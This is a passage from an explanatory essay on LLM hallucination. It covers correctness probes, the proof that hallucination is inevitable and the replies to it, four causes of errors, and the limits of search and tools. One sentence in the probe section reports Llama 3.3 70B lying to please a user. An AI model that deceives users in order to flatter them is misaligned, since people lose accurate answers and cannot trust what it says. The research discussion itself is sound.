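The probes may be learning something other than correctness. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions are longer than its right ones, a probe can succeed by measuring length, but it will fail where length is unrelated to correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers each got both words equally often, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word helped on its own.

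The probes were trained only on trivia, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On two new sets of questions, they beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA's obscure facts. These scores are all above chance, so some of the signal carries over, but 0.57 is too low to be of much use for deciding when to abstain.

Training probes on more varied data may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly when Llama 3.3 70B was lying to please a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well as the best specialized ones. So a probe that fails on a new subject may be detecting the wrong pattern, and the model may still have some sign of its errors there. But training a probe for a subject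 requires checked answers, and developers have few of those for most everyday questions.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no amount of elicitation or training could remove hallucination completely. They treat a language model as a program h that gives one output for every input, and truth as a function f that gives the correct one. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input s for which h(s) differs from f(s).

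The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three models and three questions. Choose a correct answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second that differs from the second model's, and so on. Each model is now wrong about at least one question. The method also works for an infinite list of models and questions, with each stage of a model's training counted as a separate model:

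f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i

If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but it defines the truth based on the models' answers. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of truths that the model gets wrong, which doesn't mean that a model must be wrong about actual birthdays or capital cities. Their result for models with a limited time to answer is closer to practice, since such models must fail at tasks that take longer.

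Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives another answer. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This is correct by the usual definition of a hallucination, since the proof limits how many questions a model can answer correctly but doesn't require it to answer the rest. However, to abstain on the right questions, a model has to recognize which ones it would get wrong, and neither the proof nor the reply addresses whether it can.

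Another reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts the proof but denies that it matters much in practice. A model that erred only on questions longer than a million words would err on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ask one.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the proof that models need outside help from document search and human checking. Both are probably useful, but the proof gives no special reason to prefer search, because a model connected to a fixed database is also a program and the same argument applies to it.

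### Four errors and their causes

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone whose obituary appeared once in the training text. The model may have stored the date but be unable to recall it, in which case more reasoning or a more detailed question could help. If it never stored the date, no incentive can elicit it. In both cases the singleton bound still allows the model to abstain, and the model could use features like those found in Gemma to detect that the name is unfamiliar. So when it invents a date, its failure to give the correct one is a capability limit, but its failure to express doubt is often an elicitation failure.

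DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in DEEPSEEK for a different reason. Such a model may be unable to count letters without spelling the word out. More training text would probably not have helped much, because the model was not missing a fact about the word. But DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, spelled the word out and got the count right, so training could bring out the ability to count step by step.

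An invented citation can combine several failures. The model may have stored a real title that it can't recall, and a familiar author's name may suppress the features that would make it decline to answer, as Karpathy's name did. Rewarding abstention would help only if training taught the model to distinguish knowing an author from knowing the author's papers. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking a model whether an answer was true always revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely the model was to write that answer, so a model that writes a title and then checks it may do better.

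Some questions have no answer that anyone can find, such as what a particular medieval farmer called his dog. The only skill that matters here is recognizing that the question can't be answered. Models seem to have some of this skill before reinforcement learning, since that training made them refuse fewer mathematics problems with missing information. Much of their failure on unanswerable questions is therefore a failure to elicit this skill.

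### What search and tools change

Search and tools mainly help with answers that the model lacks. A model can look up an obituary, check whether a paper exists, or run a one-line program to count letters, but it first has to recognize that it needs to. A familiar name that stops a model from declining a question might also stop it from searching. Calderon and colleagues see the same problem with reasoning. The leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning first, so if a model skips reasoning on some questions to save computation, it has to recognize when its first answer isn't good enough.

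A developer could try to avoid the problem by making the model search before every factual answer, but searching would cost money and take time, and users like fast answers. Even then, the model might misread what it finds or guess when it finds nothing. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with the three-way reward, giving Llama 3.1 8B documents to consult raised its share of correct answers a great deal but lowered its error rate only slightly. The documents mostly turned abstentions into correct answers and helped much less with the questions the model had gotten wrong. Larger models may use documents better.
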